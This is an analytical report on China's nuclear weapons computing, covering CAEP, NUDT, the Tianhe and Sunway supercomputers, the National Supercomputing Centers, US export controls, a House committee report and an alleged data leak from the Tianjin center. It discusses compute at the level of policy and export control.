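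In *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026*, Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026) estimate that China has about 620 warheads. They think a significantly different design would probably need new explosive tests. China could avoid these tests by making simpler designs around an explosive package it has already tested and relying on advanced simulation and subcritical experiments, which use nuclear material but do not produce a self-sustaining chain reaction. If they are right, more computing helps CAEP adapt and maintain existing designs, but a faster machine alone would not give China a new type of warhead.

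The United States disputes that China has stopped testing. In February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, the US under secretary of state for arms control, accused China of carrying out a nuclear test with an explosive yield on 22 June 2020. China's ambassador called the accusation "completely groundless". Kristensen and colleagues report that the treaty's monitoring organisation detected two small seismic events near China's Lop Nur test site that day but could not establish their cause. NORSAR, a Norwegian seismic monitoring body, could not rule out a small earthquake. US officials have published no further evidence. If the accusation is true, CAEP has some test data from after 1996, but it would still need simulations to interpret them.

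### Where CAEP computes

The best-documented CAEP machine is at the Beijing Computational Science Research Center. According to the House Select Committee on China, researchers from that center, the Harbin Institute of Technology and two American universities ran simulations on "the Tianhe-2JK" there for a 2024 paper on magnetic ordering. The name suggests that the machine is related to Tianhe-2, the NUDT machine in Guangzhou. If so, CAEP's scientists have had at least one computer designed by the army university on their own premises and did not always need to use a public center. CAEP has also bought Intel and Nvidia chips despite being on the Entity List.

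Tianhe-2JK probably does not run warhead programs, since researchers used it for a project with American co-authors. Weapons laboratories normally keep secret calculations on computers with no connection to outside users. CAEP presumably has such computers in Beijing or Mianyang, but their size and chips are unknown. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese foundation that studied how China produces warheads, found that China discloses very little compared with the United States and Russia.

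Scientists usually thank the center that gave them computer time, so published acknowledgements offer one way to test BIS's 2015 statement linking the shared machines Tianhe-1A and Tianhe-2 to "nuclear explosive activities". The House committee describes four papers from 2023 to 2025 whose authors used one of these two machines, and a fifth whose authors acknowledged the Zhengzhou center. It names no CAEP institute as an author affiliation on any of the five. One of the Tianhe-1A papers is about nuclear fission, but it is weak evidence for the US claim, because fission theory is an ordinary subject in university physics and the paper's authors came from Michigan State University and Peking University.

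This is weak evidence against the claim as well. The committee looked only at papers supported by the US Department of Energy, and nobody would expect those papers, or any journal article, to contain a warhead calculation.

CAEP prepares its software for Chinese supercomputers in general. The software center wanted people to adapt its programs to new machine designs, including those that combine different kinds of processor. The first topic in the 2024 call is a method for running three-dimensional particle transport simulations on Chinese-made machines of this kind. According to the foundation, conventional methods are hard to divide among many processors and make poor use of nearby data. The Tianhe and Sunway lines both fit the description, but the call names no computer or site. A framework such as JASMIN makes the location even harder to infer, because one of its purposes is to spare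 physicists from rewriting their programs for each machine.

The US claim is plausible, especially if read broadly. Since "nuclear explosive activities" include research, calculating how a metal behaves under shock could count if CAEP wanted the result for a warhead. CAEP could run that calculation on a shared machine without revealing a design, and keep complete weapon simulations on its own computers. Proving the claim would require records of who had accounts at the Tianjin and Guangzhou centers and how much computing time they used, which neither government has published.

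### AI research

CAEP's openly advertised AI work mostly aims to reduce the computation that simulations need. Only one of the 32 topics in the 2024 call mentions deep learning by name. It is for a model that predicts how metals crack and fail under strong shock. The researchers would first simulate the damage at several scales, from tiny defects to the whole piece of metal, then train a network to predict the outcome from the metal's structure and the force of the shock. A large simulation could use the network in each cell instead of repeating the detailed calculation.

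Two other topics are close to machine learning. One is a method for identifying the features of a parallel program that determine its speed and power use on a very large computer. The other is a simplified, faster model of gases in sealed spaces, linked to measurements of the real object.

A researcher at CAEP's Beijing institute helped colleagues at Princeton develop Deep Potential, a method that trains a neural network on quantum-mechanical calculations and then uses it to predict the forces between atoms. Training usually takes between a few hours and a week on one graphics chip. Supercomputers are used afterwards, to run large simulations with the trained network. In 2020 a team including the same researcher won the Gordon Bell Prize, a leading award in supercomputing, for using the method to simulate more than 100 million atoms on nearly all of Summit, a US Department of Energy supercomputer.

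Training such models takes far less computation than the large-scale training that an AI agreement would be concerned with, as a rough calculation shows. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per weight for each example. Suppose a damage model has 10 million weights and is trained on 10 million examples, 100 times each. That would take 6 × 10^16 operations, or about two and a half minutes on one H100 running at 40 percent of its peak FP16 speed. A model that needed a thousand times as many operations would take under two days. By contrast, a language model with 100 billion weights, trained on 10 trillion fragments of text, needs 6 × 10^24 operations, which would take one H100 about 475 years and 10,000 of them about 17 days.

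Producing the examples probably takes CAEP much more computing than training on them, because each example may be a physics simulation in FP64. This kind of AI therefore adds to the demand for simulation machines and needs few AI chips. The call does not mention language models, but CAEP would be unlikely to seek them through a fund for outside basic research. It could be training one on its own simulation computers if they handle short number formats well.

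### The House committee's findings

The House Select Committee on China released its report on 17 December 2025, together with the House intelligence committee. Investigators searched publication data for papers from June 2023 to June 2025 whose authors acknowledged Department of Energy funding or support and worked with Chinese institutions. They then looked up the institutions and authors in Chinese-language sources. The Select Committee counted about 4,350 papers, of which about 2,200 involved what it calls China's defence research and industrial base, a category wide enough to include Peking and Tsinghua universities. At least 24 of all the papers counted, or about one in 180, involved CAEP or its affiliates.

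The 24 are also a small part of CAEP's output. Rankless' *China Academy of Engineering Physics*, a page of publication statistics, counts about 14,100 papers by CAEP authors over recent decades. The leading topics are energetic materials, laser plasmas and nuclear materials.

Most of the six cases the committee describes concern CAEP's more open branches. Three involve HPSTAR, including one about a scientist who moved from Brookhaven National Laboratory to Shanghai and took a visiting post there. A fourth concerns the paper that used Tianhe-2JK. In a fifth, researchers at several Californian universities studied superconductivity with CAEP's nuclear physicists. The research is mostly basic physics, such as magnetism and the behaviour of materials under pressure. The committee argues that these fields overlap with weapons design and testing, as much of physics does.

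The remaining case, the closest to weapons work, is a study of high-altitude nuclear explosions that CAEP researchers published in 2025. They used software from the Flash Center, a university group partly funded by the US nuclear weapons agency. The committee concludes that China's weapons program repurposed American software to model detonations, but the acknowledgement it quotes establishes only that the researchers used the software and who had paid for it. The study appears to have had no American co-authors, so it is evidence of access to software rather than collaboration. Modelling the effects of a high-altitude explosion is also useful for protecting satellites and electronics, and is a different task from designing the warhead.

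The report contains some errors, so its details should be treated with caution. It says the Zhengzhou supercomputing center was listed in 2015 for a nuclear reason, but BIS listed the center in 2021 on broader military grounds. It also wrongly counts Lawrence Berkeley as one of the US nuclear weapons agency's three laboratories. An acknowledgement of "support" can mean a research grant or a few days at a laboratory's X-ray source, and the committee concedes that references to laboratory-wide contracts don't show how much help was given.

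Co-authorship shows that two people worked on the same published problem, but not that CAEP used the result in a weapon or that the American partner supplied anything CAEP lacked. RAND's *Shanghai Institute of Applied Physics*, a profile of a different Chinese institute, cautions that publication data alone cannot even tie specific funding to individual researchers. The listing of CAEP's affiliates does not settle the matter either, since it does not bar publishable fundamental research. The committee's stronger argument is that years of joint work can pass on skills and contacts that no single paper reveals. By its count, CAEP has hired at least 57 scientists from abroad through one state recruitment program.

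China's embassy in Washington replied that the committee "has long smeared and attacked China for political purposes" and that some US politicians were obstructing normal scientific exchange. The remarks that Klepper and Tang reported for the Associated Press did not address the CAEP papers. The Department of Energy said it would review the report to "better assess, understand, and validate its assertions". A related bill to cut off federal research money for such partnerships passed the House but did not make it into that year's defence act. Scientists had opposed it as too broad, and more than 750 American faculty members and senior university staff had asked Congress for "very careful and targeted measures".

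## The military computer builders: the National University of Defense Technology and the Jiangnan Institute

NUDT designed both of the computers in BIS's 2015 finding, but public centers house them and many other organisations run programs on them. The Jiangnan Institute has a similar, less well documented connection with the Sunway machines. Reports about these institutions often don't distinguish between designing a computer, owning it and using it. The distinction matters because BIS identified the designer and the sites in 2015, but not the user supposedly doing nuclear work.

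### How an army university comes to build civilian computers

A supercomputer's designer chooses or develops the processors, links thousands of them with a fast network and writes the software that lets them work together on one problem. The owner pays for the machine, houses it and decides who can use it. Users send in their programs, often from another city.

NUDT's main role has been designing supercomputers. TOP500 lists Tianhe-2A, the upgraded version of Tianhe-2, at the Guangzhou center, with NUDT as the vendor. A national research program and the governments of Guangdong Province and Guangzhou funded the original Tianhe-2.

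National research funds also support the design work. *Programming Bare-Metal Accelerators with Heterogeneous Threading Models* (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) credits China's National Key Research and Development Program with supporting software for the MT-3000, a processor for NUDT's exascale machines. The paper, published seven years after BIS listed NUDT, also credits a grant from Britain's Royal Society. One of its seven authors works at the University of Leeds.

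Both sides probably benefit. The city gets a famous machine and computer time to sell or grant, while the university gets to build its designs at full scale, which its own budget might not allow. The armed forces can later order a smaller version of a machine that already works. Tianhe-2JK, at CAEP's Beijing research center, may be one such version.

NUDT, which designed Tianhe-2, also works closely with the Guangzhou center that owns it. Lu Yutong, the center's director, presented the plan for NUDT's new accelerator chip at a conference in Frankfurt in 2015, according to HPCwire (2017). The Next Platform's *China Intercepts U.S. Restrictions with Homegrown Supercomputer Chips* reports that she also said that year that NUDT's team was continuing to work on major applications for Tianhe-2. NUDT was therefore also a user of the machine. The work on Tianhe-2 included fluid dynamics and aircraft,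 which have both civilian and military uses.

### Tianhe-1A and Tianhe-2

Tianhe-1A led the TOP500 in November 2010 with 2.57 petaflop/s in FP64. It got most of its speed from American Intel processors and Nvidia graphics chips, while NUDT contributed the network and the overall design. TOP500 also lists another Tianhe-1A system, from 2012, at the Guangzhou center, with about a twelfth of that speed. The shared name may be why BIS connected two computer names with three cities.

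Tianhe-2 followed in 2013. According to IEEE Spectrum, it had 32,000 Intel processors and 48,000 Intel coprocessors, chips that take over the heaviest arithmetic from the main processors. It reached 33.86 petaflop/s on the Linpack test and led the ranking for three years. The coprocessors supplied about seven-eighths of its peak speed, so any large upgrade depended on getting better ones.

### The Tianhe-2 upgrade after the listing

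NUDT planned to install Knights Landing, Intel's next coprocessor, and pass 100 petaflop/s of peak speed in 2016, according to TOP500. US officials intervened before BIS listed the university. WikiChip quotes an Intel spokesman as saying that the Commerce Department told the company in August that it needed a licence to ship parts for specific supercomputer projects. Intel applied and the department refused. eWeek dates the notice to 2014, about six months before the listing.

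Intel's customer for these parts was Inspur, a Chinese server maker, not NUDT. BIS can impose this kind of licence requirement by writing to one seller. The 2015 listing then extended the requirement to every seller.

NUDT replaced the Intel coprocessors with its own chip, the Matrix-2000. Each of its 128 cores can do 16 FP64 operations per cycle at 1.2 billion cycles a second, so the chip can do about 2.46 trillion operations a second, roughly two and a half times as many as the old Intel part. HPCwire reported that the full upgrade includes 35,584 of the new chips, which would supply about 87 of the machine's 95 petaflop/s. Feldman (2017) puts the peak before the upgrade at 54.9 petaflop/s.

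The work ran at least a year late. In late September 2017 the upgrade was only about a quarter complete and was due to be finished in November. But NUDT reached almost the speed it had planned. TOP500 now lists the machine with a peak of 100.7 petaflop/s and a Linpack score of 61.4 petaflop/s, which still ranked it 31st in June 2025.

Tianhe-2 lost first place to Sunway TaihuLight in June 2016, and would probably have lost it even with the Intel parts. The original machine achieved about 62 percent of its peak speed on Linpack. At that rate, a 100-petaflop/s upgrade would have scored about 62 petaflop/s, compared with TaihuLight's 93.

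The US restrictions probably turned the Matrix-2000 from a side project into a necessity for NUDT, which was already planning the chip before the ban, according to WikiChip. HPCwire's account suggests instead that the embargo prompted the chip, since it credits NUDT with designing a replacement in about two years afterward. Even with the new chip, Tianhe-2A still depended on American technology because it used Intel's main processors.

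The upgraded machine has 35,584 Intel processors, according to HPCwire, about 3,600 more than IEEE Spectrum counted in the original in 2013. They are from the same Ivy Bridge generation as the original processors, although in 2015 The Next Platform had expected the upgrade to use the newer Haswell model. The extra processors may have come from stock bought before the ban.

Less is known about where the Matrix-2000 was made. Dongarra told HPCwire that NUDT "claim it was fabbed in China" but that the university did not want the manufacturing process disclosed. Without knowing the factory, outsiders cannot tell how much the chip's production depended on American equipment.

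### The MT-3000 and Tianhe-3

In 2017, The Next Platform's *China Arms Upgraded Tianhe-2A Hybrid Supercomputer* raised the possibility that a successor would pair the accelerator with a Chinese main processor. NUDT later put both on one chip, the MT-3000, and no longer needed Intel.

The MT-3000 has 16 ordinary processor cores, which run the operating system, and 96 control cores. Each control core directs 16 accelerator cores, which all carry out the same instruction at once. The 1,536 accelerator cores each have three units that multiply two numbers and add the result to a third. At 1.2 billion cycles a second, the accelerator cores can do about 11.1 trillion FP64 operations a second, most of the 11.6 trillion that Fang and colleagues give for the whole chip.

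They also report 45.4 billion operations per second per watt, more than four times the efficiency of the Matrix-2000. Simpler cores and a newer manufacturing process probably each explain part of the gain.

The accelerator's simplicity makes it harder to program. No operating system runs on its cores, so each program has to manage the hardware itself, including moving data between several kinds of memory. NUDT wrote a compiler, a mathematics library and two programming interfaces from scratch to make this easier. One of the interfaces follows OpenCL, an international standard, so that people can reuse existing programs.

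The largest known MT-3000 machine is Tianhe-3. *Unfolding an Atomistic World* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that it has more than 110,000 processors and a peak of 1.6 exaflop/s in FP64. These figures are not quite consistent with the paper's figure of 11.5 trillion operations a second per processor. At that rate, 110,000 processors would reach only about 1.27 exaflop/s, and reaching 1.6 would take nearly 140,000.

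Tom's Hardware also reports a machine called Tianhe Xingyi with MT-3000 chips, whose specifications are secret. Neither Tianhe-3 nor its Sunway rival has ever appeared in the TOP500. China had submitted no new machine of that class for years until LineShine entered the list in June 2026.

Some users of Tianhe-3, such as Han and colleagues, have no part in designing or owning it. They work at Tsinghua University, Peking University, the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Sun Yat-sen University, and they simulated how radiation and heat damage the steel of a nuclear reactor vessel. The work concerns the lifetime of power stations, not weapons. Their largest test on Tianhe-3 used 8,192 processors. They trained their program's neural network on single Nvidia A100 chips and used Tianhe-3 only to run it.

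Others have tried running language models on the MT-3000. Lu, Luan and colleagues at Beihang University in Beijing write in *Bandwidth-Aware LLM Inference on Heterogeneous Many-Core Supercomputers* (2026) that people still use these machines mostly for traditional scientific computing, such as molecular dynamics, and that deep-learning programs leave much of the hardware idle.

The main obstacle is memory bandwidth. An MT-3000 can fetch about 120 gigabytes a second from its main memory, compared with 900 for Nvidia's V100, a chip from 2017. Its accelerator cores need to do 135 operations on each byte they fetch to reach their peak FP32 speed. Lu and colleagues calculate that a straightforward way of multiplying large matrices allows only about 15, which would limit the chip to roughly a ninth of that speed.

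They got around much of this by keeping data in the small, fast memories close to the cores and writing the critical routines by hand. Their FP16 routines reached up to 70 percent of peak speed. In tests that matched the systems by peak speed, a Llama model with 7 billion weights produced text 67 to 84 percent faster on the MT-3000 system than on an A800, Nvidia's version of the A100 for China. These tests measured inference, which is running a finished model. Training also has to calculate and store corrections to every weight, so the result does not show that the MT-3000 trains models well.

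### Phytium

Phytium, a processor company based in Tianjin, has several links with NUDT, although BIS did not mention the university when it listed the company in 2021. The clearest link is the name Feiteng, which appears in one of Phytium's aliases, Tianjin Feiteng Information Technology, and which NUDT used for the processors it designed for parts of Tianhe-1A and Tianhe-2.

Phytium's addresses are also consistent with a connection to NUDT. Its entry lists offices in Beijing and in Tianjin, Changsha and Guangzhou, the three cities where the supercomputing centers that BIS listed with NUDT are located. The Changsha office is in Kaifu District, as are all of NUDT's listed addresses. Tom's Hardware also describes a Tianhe design that combines Phytium's processors with Matrix accelerators.

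Phytium therefore looks like the commercial outlet for a family of processors that began at NUDT. The evidence does not show that NUDT owns or controls Phytium, or that Phytium's ordinary customers do military work.

### The Jiangnan Institute and the Sunway line

The Sunway line of computers is connected to the military through the Jiangnan Institute. In *Addition of Entities to the Entity List and Revision of an Entry* (2019), the US Bureau of Industry and Security found that the army owns the institute, but it provided no supporting document and named no Sunway computer.

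Less public information is available about the Jiangnan Institute than about NUDT. The institute and the National Supercomputing Center in Wuxi both have addresses in the city's Binhu district, but TOP500 credits the center's Sunway TaihuLight to the National Research Center of Parallel Computer Engineering and Technology. The institute may well have done much of the design, but its exact share is uncertain.

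The processors also involve chip designers in Shanghai and Chengdu, which BIS listed in 2021. Both have aliases that include "Shenwei", the Chinese name for Sunway. Because TaihuLight already used Chinese processors, the refusal to license Intel's chips did not delay it as it did Tianhe-2.

Its successor, often called New Sunway, has 107,520 processors and a peak of 1.5 exaflop/s in FP64, according to Han and colleagues. The processor, the SW26010 Pro, has six groups of cores, each with one management core and 64 compute cores. Han and colleagues ran the same steel simulation on up to 16,384 of these processors, and other researchers have trained AI models on the machine.

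### NUDT's role in each Tianhe machine

| Machine | NUDT as designer | Owner or host | NUDT as user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tianhe-1A | Yes | Tianjin center, with a small version in Guangzhou | Not established |
| Tianhe-2 and 2A | Yes | Guangzhou center | Yes, for its own application work |
| Tianhe-2JK | Probably, judging by the name | CAEP's Beijing Computational Science Research Center | Not established |
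| Tianhe-3 | Yes | Tianjin center, by most accounts | At least on a prototype, to test its software |

NUDT does not appear as the owner of any of these machines. The university and a supercomputing center are both in Changsha, so they are easy to confuse. Dongarra describes the center as the "location of NUDT" in HPCwire's article, but BIS gave the two separate entries.

BIS also did not say in 2015 that NUDT itself does nuclear weapons calculations, although its finding is easy to read that way.

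### NUDT's AI research

The university's recent AI papers mostly deal with interpreting data from military-style sensors. *Dynamic High-frequency Convolution for Infrared Small Target Detection* (2026), which involved NUDT lecturer Xinyi Ying, concerns heat images where a target such as a distant aircraft may fill only a few pixels. *Dualformer* (2026), which involved NUDT professor Zhitao Huang, presents a neural network for analysing radio signals without knowing their format in advance. Regulators do this kind of analysis to police the airwaves, and armies do it to intercept messages.

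The radar work is more closely related to large models. *FM4SAR-Bench 1.0* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) rates 116 AI models that could help interpret radar images taken from aircraft or satellites. These images show the ground at night and through cloud, and their uses range from disaster monitoring to target recognition. The team took results from the models' original publications and scored them with the help of an existing language model, and people then checked the scoring. The team did not train the models or rerun them on a common test.

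Vision-language models built specifically for radar did not do significantly better than those that were not. Chen and colleagues attribute this largely to a shortage of public, labelled radar images, which limits how large such models can usefully be. More chips alone would therefore not help much in this field. But a military university may have access to military radar images that other researchers lack, in which case the public shortage would be a poor guide to what it could train in secret.

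Size can also be a disadvantage on a battlefield. The Citizen's *Chinese military researchers use US AI models to develop defence systems* cites a Reuters review and describes a 2024 NUDT paper on image processing for drones. The researchers trained a small model to imitate a larger one, a technique called distillation, so that the small model would fit on the aircraft.

Patents are the best public evidence of which chips this kind of work uses. Reuters found 35 applications that mention Nvidia's A100 and 15 that mention Huawei's Ascend chips, according to DroneXL (2025). The applications came from NUDT and the "Seven Sons", a group of universities with close ties to the defence industry. Tom's Hardware names NUDT among the main filers of the A100 applications. One from June 2025, by another military school, the Rocket Force University of Engineering, describes training a model to detect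 targets in images taken from above.

The Jerusalem Post, which carried the Reuters report, notes that patents do not necessarily describe working technology and that Reuters could not tell when the chips reached China. The United States did not ban A100 exports to China until September 2022, so earlier purchases may have been legal. A patent application doesn't show how many chips the researchers had, or whether they owned them, borrowed them or rented time on someone else's.

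None of this published work involves training a large language model. A network that picks out a few warm pixels or sorts radio signals can usually be trained on a handful of chips, and a survey of other people's models needs hardly any. NUDT could be training something much larger without publishing it, and it has better access than most universities to people who know how to run very large computers. But that is an inference from its capabilities, since neither its papers nor the patents show it.

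## The National Supercomputing Centers and who uses them

Universities and city governments run most of the public centers that house the Tianhe and Sunway machines. Scientists and companies use the centers, and weapons engineers probably use the one in Tianjin. No center is known to publish a full list of its users, so outsiders rely on research papers, the centers' publicity and, since February 2026, files that a seller claims came from the Tianjin center.

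### Approval, money and hosts

The Ministry of Science and Technology designates the national centers. It approved the first, in Tianjin, in May 2009. Xinhua's *Supercomputing centers unveil new engine for innovation in China* (2019) lists the next five as Shenzhen, Jinan, Changsha, Guangzhou and Wuxi. Approval can take two steps, as it did in Zhengzhou. The ministry allowed construction to start there in April 2019, then accepted the finished center and added it to the national series in early 2021, according to Zhengzhou University's *Zhengzhou National Super-computing Center officially approved* (2021).

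Japan's science ministry, MEXT (2025), described the finances of seven centers, using mainly their websites. The central government pays part of the cost, and provinces and cities pay much of the rest. Changsha's center cost more than 700 million yuan, or about $100 million. Jinan's figure is 10.8 billion yuan, but it covers a science park with 690,000 square meters of floor space.

Local governments expect a return on this money. Wuxi gives companies vouchers for cheap computer time, and the Tianjin center claims to have contributed more than 70 billion yuan to the regional economy. This pressure gives the centers a good reason to accept almost any paying customer.

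| City | Host or operator | Main machine | Entity List |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tianjin | City government and NUDT | Tianhe-1A; Tianhe-3 | Since 2015 |
| Changsha | Hunan University | A newer Tianhe with a peak of 200 petaflop/s | Since 2015 |
| Guangzhou | Sun Yat-sen University | Tianhe-2A; Tianhe Xingyi | Since 2015 |
| Shenzhen | The center itself, with national, provincial and city funding | LineShine | Since 2021 |
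| Jinan | Shandong Computing Center, affiliated with Qilu University of Technology | Sunway BlueLight; an exascale prototype | Since 2021 |
| Wuxi | City government | Sunway TaihuLight | Since 2021 |
| Zhengzhou | Zhengzhou University | Songshan | Since 2021 |
| Kunshan | Not established | Unnamed, with a reported peak of 300 petaflop/s | Not in the 2015 or 2021 rules |
| Chengdu | Not established | Unnamed, with a reported peak of 100 petaflop/s | Not in the 2015 or 2021 rules |

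Some of these details are uncertain. MEXT took its list of machines from news articles and a GitHub page. It places New Sunway in Wuxi but marks this as a guess, because nobody has disclosed the machine's location. MEXT also seems to have confused two centers in one passage, which says Changsha's money came from a plan for Henan, Zhengzhou's province.

Units are another source of error. Sun Yat-sen University's *The National Supercomputing Center* gives the peak speed of Tianhe-2 as 10.07 petaflop/s, a tenth of the TOP500 figure for the upgraded machine. Chinese writers often count speeds in units of 10^16, so a translator probably dropped a zero. MEXT repeats the mistake. It also gives 200 petaflop/s for the Shenzhen center's new system, but LineShine, the machine now there, has scored more than ten times that.

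### Civilian hosts and military customers

The Jinan center, also called the Shandong Computing Center, is older than the national program. It dates from 1976 and is affiliated with Qilu University of Technology, a provincial university, according to Radio Free Asia's *US-sanctioned Jinan Supercomputing Center still gets Nvidia AI products* (2026), though MEXT names Shandong University as its partner. At the end of 2019 it had more than 180 staff, most of them researchers. It trains master's students, and its projects include an AI model for traditional Chinese medicine and a data platform for managing the Yellow River basin. This description would also fit a large university computing department.

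The Guangzhou and Shenzhen centers are also closely tied to Sun Yat-sen University, a civilian university, because one of its professors, Lu Yutong, directs both. The Shenzhen center has two sites, according to Lockwood. The older one opened in 2011, and the newer one houses LineShine, which the center first switched on in December 2025. A commercial cloud arm shares the center's organisation. In 2024 the center won 13 research grants from national, provincial and city programs, worth about 25 million yuan.

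These civilian hosts have military connections. NUDT co-founded the Guangzhou center with the province, the city and Sun Yat-sen University, and it provides technical support to the center in Changsha.

Tianjin's center is the least civilian of the seven. MEXT lists NUDT and the city government among the bodies that direct it. The center has released version 4.0 of GalaxyEDS, a simulation program meant to replace foreign software in aviation, energy and weapons. MEXT compiled this from the center's own publications, so it is fairly strong evidence that the center wants customers in the weapons industry, though it does not show what those customers calculate.

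The centers' AI work is also mixed. The Tianjin center has tested its own large language model with police, hospitals and insurers. The Guangzhou center supports the development of large AI models, according to *Tech foundation of future industries* (Li, 2025). In 2023 the science ministry approved plans for a public AI computing platform at the Zhengzhou center (Zhengzhou Evening News, 2023).

Weapons institutions elsewhere also support open science. France's atomic energy commission, whose military division looks after the country's nuclear weapons, also runs a computing center for university and industrial researchers.

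### How a job runs

A user of a shared supercomputer first needs an account, which the operator can charge for computer time. The user then logs in over a network, uploads a program and its data, and writes a short script stating which program to run, for how long, and on how many nodes (the separate computers that make up the machine). *南京医科大学高性能计算平台使用手册* (2025), Nanjing Medical University's manual for its own cluster, describes these steps, which are standard on large shared machines around the world.

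The script waits in a queue until a program called a scheduler finds enough free nodes and starts the job. The scheduler in Nanjing is Slurm, which is widely used. The nodes read their data from shared storage, do the calculation and write the results back. The user downloads the results, and the scheduler gives the nodes to the next job in the queue.

A supercomputer can switch between very different jobs without any change to its hardware. In the morning, the nodes' memory might hold air pressures and temperatures for a weather forecast; in the afternoon, the density of a steel plate as a projectile hits it; and overnight, the weights of an AI model. The AI job would be very slow on Tianhe-1A, but newer machines such as LineShine handle the short number formats that AI uses.

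A job submitted to the scheduler must specify its size and running time, but not its purpose. Users can give their programs any name, and even an accurate name may not identify the purpose, because software that models a car crash can also model a shell hitting armour. The center's records can therefore show which account used how many nodes, and for how long, without showing what the work was for.

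Military work could also be a small part of the total. Zhengzhou's Songshan has about 3,800 nodes, or some 33 million node-hours a year. A 500-node job run for 24 hours every week would use less than 2 percent of that. This would be a substantial amount of computing for a weapons designer, but it would hardly affect the center's other customers.

### American-funded research on the listed machines

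The five US-funded papers that the House Select Committee on China linked to the listed centers are mostly ordinary basic science. Apart from the one on nuclear fission, their subjects were:

- the surface of hematite, an iron oxide
- crystals made of very thin alternating layers
- a model of how protons and neutrons pair up in a nucleus
- the heat treatment of layered materials for electronics

The co-authors included staff at three US national laboratories, Oak Ridge, Brookhaven and Argonne.

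These papers are good evidence that scientists use the centers for open research. In 2024, for example, nine years after BIS listed the Guangzhou center, a team from Chang'an University and the University of Southern California published hematite simulations run on Tianhe-2. The fission paper shows that researchers were still doing publishable physics on Tianhe-1A some 15 years after it led the TOP500.

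The House Select Committee on China, by contrast, describes the centers as critical infrastructure for the Chinese military, and argues that American scientists who use them expose their algorithms and data to it. Part of this argument is sound, because whoever controls a computer's storage can usually read unencrypted files on it. But the five papers' authors published their results anyway, and the papers do not show that anyone copied the authors' software. Because the papers were chosen for their American funding, they also do not show how much of the centers' work is civilian and how much is military.

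### The data allegedly taken from Tianjin

On 6 February 2026 an account called FlamingChina posted sample files on Telegram and claimed to have more than 10 petabytes of data, allegedly from the Tianjin center. The account linked the data to NUDT, the Aviation Industry Corporation of China and the Commercial Aircraft Corporation of China, among others. In *A hacker has allegedly breached one of China’s supercomputers*, Yee reported for CNN that a limited preview cost thousands of dollars and full access hundreds of thousands.

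According to Yee, the Tianjin center has more than 6,000 clients, including defence agencies, but this figure counts customers rather than known victims. Tom's Hardware's *10 petabytes of sensitive data stolen from China's National Supercomputing Center* cites CNN but describes data stolen from 6,000 state-controlled entities, which CNN had not reported.

CNN named two specialists who had examined samples. Dakota Cary of the security company SentinelOne said they were what he would expect from a supercomputing center. Marc Hofer, who writes the NetAskari blog, also thought they were genuine. His post *China's massive data leak of military secrets* gives more detail than CNN's report but does not independently confirm it, because he was one of CNN's sources.

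Hofer found simulations of how weapons affect particular targets and materials. One document, a 2025 test report on a bunker-busting munition, was marked as classified for ten years at the "secret" level, the lowest of China's three. The report included physical models of several bunkers, an aircraft carrier and HIMARS, an American rocket launcher that Taiwan has bought. Other files were harder to interpret. Hofer thought one set of radar data might have come from a weather radar, and he stressed that he was not a weapons expert.

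The seller's most doubtful claim is the size of the collection. The samples came to a few gigabytes, less than a millionth of the advertised total, and a seller has an obvious reason to exaggerate. Hofer said he did not know whether the seller really had 10 petabytes. For comparison, the Guangzhou center's Tianhe-2 has about 19 petabytes of storage.

The origin of the files is also unconfirmed. CNN could not verify it, and the Chinese government had not acknowledged any theft, according to BGR's *China Just Allegedly Suffered The Biggest Hack In The Country's History*. Even if the documents are genuine, they could have come from one of the center's clients, although the samples included screenshots that appeared to show the center's own file system.

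If the files are genuine and came from the center, they are the most direct public evidence that engineers use a National Supercomputing Center for weapons work. They are much weaker support for the 2015 US statement about nuclear explosive activities. The weapons reviewers described were bombs and missiles, and neither Hofer's post nor CNN's report mentions CAEP. The seller's list of subjects includes fusion simulation, but civilian laboratories study fusion too.

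### Would weapons work have its own partition?

The munitions engineers and the physicists may not have shared any nodes, even if both used the Tianjin center, because operators can divide a supercomputer into partitions. There are two quite different ways to secure a partition.

The weaker way to isolate classified work is in software. The center reserves a queue for approved accounts and hides their files from other users, but the nodes still share a network and storage with the rest of the machine. An administrator can move nodes in or out of this partition in minutes, so the same nodes could do classified work one day and weather forecasting the next.

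A physically separate partition has its own nodes, storage and login system, with no connection to the open machine. Military jobs would then no longer run on the same hardware as weather forecasts. The center could show visitors the open part without exposing the secret part, which would be a fixed, countable set of equipment.

There is no public evidence that any of the National Supercomputing Centers has a secure partition of either kind, though a center would have little reason to advertise one. The Tianjin samples are a slight hint that any separation there was weak, since the seller had both a classified report and ordinary research files. But a careless client could have put the report on the wrong system, and the most sensitive work may be elsewhere.

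### The National Supercomputing Internet

In 2019 a science ministry official, Mei Jianping, said the next step was to connect the centers and share their resources nationwide. Construction of the National Supercomputing Internet began in April 2023, and its platform opened a year later. China Daily's *China launches national supercomputing network to boost digital economy* reported that more than 200 service providers offered over 3,200 products on the platform.

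The network's online shop, SCNet, sells AI computing, conventional supercomputing, storage and the use of whole servers. Yang reports in the Science and Technology Daily article *国产算力,撑起AI产业脊梁* that SCNet had served more than a million users and run 196 million jobs by the end of 2025. On its busiest day it handled 1.03 million jobs.

The pool includes commercial and city-run computing as well as the national centers. In October 2024 the network connected to a system that links Zhengzhou with Qingyang in Gansu Province and Hami in Xinjiang (Zhengzhou Evening News, 2024). Qingyang and Hami supply computing power, and Zhengzhou relays it. By April 2026 the whole network offered more than 3 million ordinary processor cores and 200,000 graphics chips, according to the Henan Provincial Government's *China launches largest AI4S computing cluster with 60,000 chips* (2026).

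### Sugon 8000

The network's core node is in Zhengzhou, and its main supplier is Sugon, the company BIS listed in 2019 over its acknowledged military customers. In April 2026 the node had 60,000 of Sugon's accelerator cards, twice as many as two months earlier, Chik reported in the South China Morning Post.

On 10 July Sugon announced that it had completed Sugon 8000, a system of 100,000 Chinese-made cards, and connected it to the network. *探访国家超算互联网核心节点* (Yang, 2026), a China Securities Journal report, describes cabinets of chips submerged in a clear liquid that boils as it carries away their heat.

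Sugon 8000 handles number formats from FP64 down to 8-bit whole numbers, so it can run physics simulations and train large AI models. Li Bin, a senior vice-president at Sugon, said the design does away with the traditional partitions between different kinds of computing. Because the same cards can do either job, an outsider can't count the AI hardware separately, as they could on a partitioned machine.

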